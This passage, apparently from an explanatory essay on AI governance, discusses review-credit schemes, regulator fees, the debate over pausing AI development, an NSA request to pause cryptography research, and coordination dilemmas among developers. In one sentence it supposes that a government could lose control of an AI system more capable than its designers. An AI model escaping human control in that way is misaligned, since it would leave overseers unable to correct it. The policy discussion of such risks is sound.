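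AI can also overload the institutions it is supposed to help. Scientific journals already face this problem, because AI lets researchers write papers faster than anyone can review them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes that anyone who submits a paper written by an AI agent should first earn credits by reviewing other papers. If submitting a paper takes one credit for each review it needs, reviewing grows along with submissions. A regulator could do something similar by charging developers a fee to cover the testing of each new model. Törnberg warns that a credit system may reward superficial reviews or collusion. Similarly, a regulator that depends on developers' fees might become too friendly with them.

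### Slowing AI down

Countries could slow the technology instead of speeding up government. If METR's doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete rose from 131 to 262 days, growth over the 40 months spent making a law would fall from about 630-fold to 25-fold. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading company agreed to pause.

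Supporters of slowing down argue that some mistakes can't be undone. A government can amend a bad law on chatbots, but it may not get a second chance after losing control of a system more capable than its designers. They also dispute that rapid progress is inevitable. Mowshowitz, who fears that such progress could kill everyone, notes that governments could stop the laboratories, or the laboratories could choose to stop.

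Opponents of a pause argue that it would delay new medicines and other benefits, so some people would die who might have lived. Careful developers might stop while reckless ones continued. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so progress could jump when it ended. Opponents also warn that a body strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could abuse its power.

The argument about rivals came up again over cryptography. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, though the companies' joint statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing such work, saying that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Her objection is strong against a pause by one country, but much weaker against an agreement covering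 every major developer.

Reaching such an agreement would itself be a coordination problem. 80,000 Hours points out that anyone can build a helpful tool without permission, whereas slowing down requires officials or companies to agree. It also notes that regulation could let companies spend more time on safety without being the only ones to slow down.

How hard the agreement would be to reach depends on what the companies and governments believe. If each expects to gain by racing, whatever the others do, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and need penalties for cheating. If each thinks an unsafe race would probably ruin the winner too, their situation is closer to a stag hunt, and reliable inspections of data centres might be enough. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change the incentives, as knowing the threshold did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. But developers hold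 much of that evidence and have commercial reasons not to share it, as Anthropic's redactions show.
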